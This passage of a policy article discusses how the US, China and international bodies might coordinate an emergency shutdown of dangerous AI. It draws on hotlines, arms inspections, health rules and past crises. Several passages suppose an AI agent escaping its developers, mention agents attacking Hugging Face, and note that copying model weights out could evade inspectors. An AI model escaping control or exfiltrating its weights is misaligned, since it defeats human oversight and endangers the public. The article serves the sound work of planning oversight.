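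Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military promise, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The promise also concerns who makes decisions, so a country could keep it without switching off any AI systems.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised session by November, though either government might count the conversation in Shenzhen as that session. Chinese officials were much more specific about trade. They announced that the new Board of Trade had first met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

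The channel could eventually let the two sides share evidence for a joint shutdown. It doesn't yet set a trigger, oblige either side to act or give either side a right to inspect.

### The UN, the G7 and the AI institutes

The UN has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They can help countries agree on facts and definitions, but neither can order a shutdown. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the UN's digital technology office could also write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders. The office could start without waiting for a treaty, but the procedures would only work if governments followed them.

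The G7's work on finance offers a more practical model. Its finance officials meet regularly, so in a crisis they already know one another and what other governments are worried about. In *Living Without an AI Kill Switch*, Woods (2026) wants the larger G20 to set up similar groups of experts on cyberattacks and biological threats immediately, even if the United States or China refuses to join. The groups would then write basic rules for reporting dangers.

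A group without those two countries could warn its members and help them repair their software. It could also stop AI on its own territory, including foreign models running in local data centres, but it could not stop most frontier development. Its members might have some influence through the supply chain, since the Netherlands makes machines that advanced chip factories need. Wilkinson and colleagues also think such countries could provide neutral places for negotiations.

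Several governments have AI safety or security institutes, which test models together and have agreements with leading developers. Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving the institutes formal duties in a crisis and having their international network host rapid-response teams to identify the threat and advise governments on containing it. This would put people with the right skills close to the decision. But China was not among the network's founding members in 2024, so American and Chinese experts would still need another way to examine evidence together.

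### Hotlines, arms inspections and health rules

The Moscow–Washington hotline, which the two governments set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, is the most common comparison for the new channel. Its practices would work well for the new channel too. According to ControlAI, operators send test messages every hour, so they would soon notice a broken line. The hotline also carried text, which gave leaders time to translate and think.

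A hotline helps only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US Defense Secretary. An AI hotline would need permanent staff who were required to reply even when relations were bad. The nuclear hotline connected leaders who controlled their own missiles, but the first person to know about an escaped AI agent may be an engineer at a private company.

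Arms control is the best precedent for letting a rival inspect sensitive sites. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring despite deep mistrust. Under the later New START treaty, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, with at least 32 hours' notice.

A day and a half's notice is acceptable for missiles, which a government can't easily hide in that time. It would be almost useless for checking whether AI was running, because an operator could switch the servers off before the inspectors came and on again when they left. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. Resident inspectors and permanent power meters could do a similar job at large data centres,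 but they could miss model weights being copied out over a cable, which is harder to observe than missiles leaving through a factory gate.

Inspections can also stop when relations worsen. The United States and Russia suspended New START visits during the pandemic in 2020 and had not resumed them when the treaty expired in February 2026.

Woods looks to the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which are meant to let countries report outbreaks without fear of punishment. The regulations require a government to notify the organisation within 24 hours of finding that an event may be an international emergency. A similar deadline would be a large improvement on the 15 days the AI Kill Switch Act would allow companies.

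The promise to protect countries that report outbreaks has proved hard to keep. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many countries banned travel from southern Africa within days. A government that reported an escaped AI agent might likewise face demands to close its whole AI industry. An agreement could reduce this fear by limiting the initial shutdown to the reported model and its close relatives. However, countries may gain a military advantage by keeping their AI running, which is rarely true of keeping a virus in circulation.

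### Would a crisis bring agreement?

Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis. The United States currently has little reason to restrain its industry through a treaty, and China won't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights. A disaster could change this by making inaction worse than cooperation. It would also shorten debates and weaken those who would normally block a decision.

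Their best example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks in all the major economies were in trouble at once, officials broadly understood how the losses were spreading, and central banks already had the power to act. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks.

Their example of the WannaCry attack in May 2017 is closer to an AI emergency. This malicious program locked files and demanded a ransom, and within a day it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. Some British hospitals shut down their own systems because central advice had not come early enough. A security researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name that the program contacted before it ran. The program stopped if it received an answer, which made the domain an accidental kill switch of a kind few attackers would leave in an AI agent.

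WannaCry led Britain to centralise its response to cyber emergencies, but it produced little new international governance. COVID-19 was far more destructive, but governments blamed one another, competed for vaccines and disagreed about where the virus came from. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the response to the pandemic as a failure that should not be repeated. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to cooperation if the problem is undeniable, it harms the major powers equally, people trust the relevant experts and suitable institutions already exist.

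By that standard, the July attack on Hugging Face was a poor opportunity. The victim was one company, the agents belonged to an American developer, and China suffered little direct harm. But Washington and Beijing announced their incident channel about ten weeks later. That fits the idea that a small crisis can produce a small agreement, though the timing doesn't prove that the attack led to the channel.

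A crisis may also come too late for an agreement to help. Barnett rates the obstacles to restraining AI by how easily governments could reverse them. A state's refusal to accept inspectors is reversible, and a frightening incident might well lead it to accept them. The creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse. If the crisis is such a release, governments may agree on inspections only when inspections can no longer contain the model. Nobody knows exactly when inspections would become too late, which is a strong reason not to wait for a disaster.

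A crisis could also deepen mistrust. An attack by an agent of unknown origin could lead to the same disputes over blame as the COVID-19 pandemic did. If the attack did much more damage in one country, the other might see an advantage in carrying on. A crisis that led to fighting between the United States and China would probably end the talks.

The crisis most likely to help would therefore frighten both governments and have a cause that both could check, while the model was still on machines its developer controlled. Few crises would meet all these conditions. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that preparing for a crisis is second-best and that even good preparation guarantees nothing. But drafting an agreement in advance takes little effort, and it makes a useful agreement more likely in any kind of crisis. An American-led draft on limiting hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse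 gases, was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. American and Chinese officials could similarly draft a 72-hour stop now, specifying the duty officers, the form of evidence and the restart rules, and leaving only the name of the model blank.
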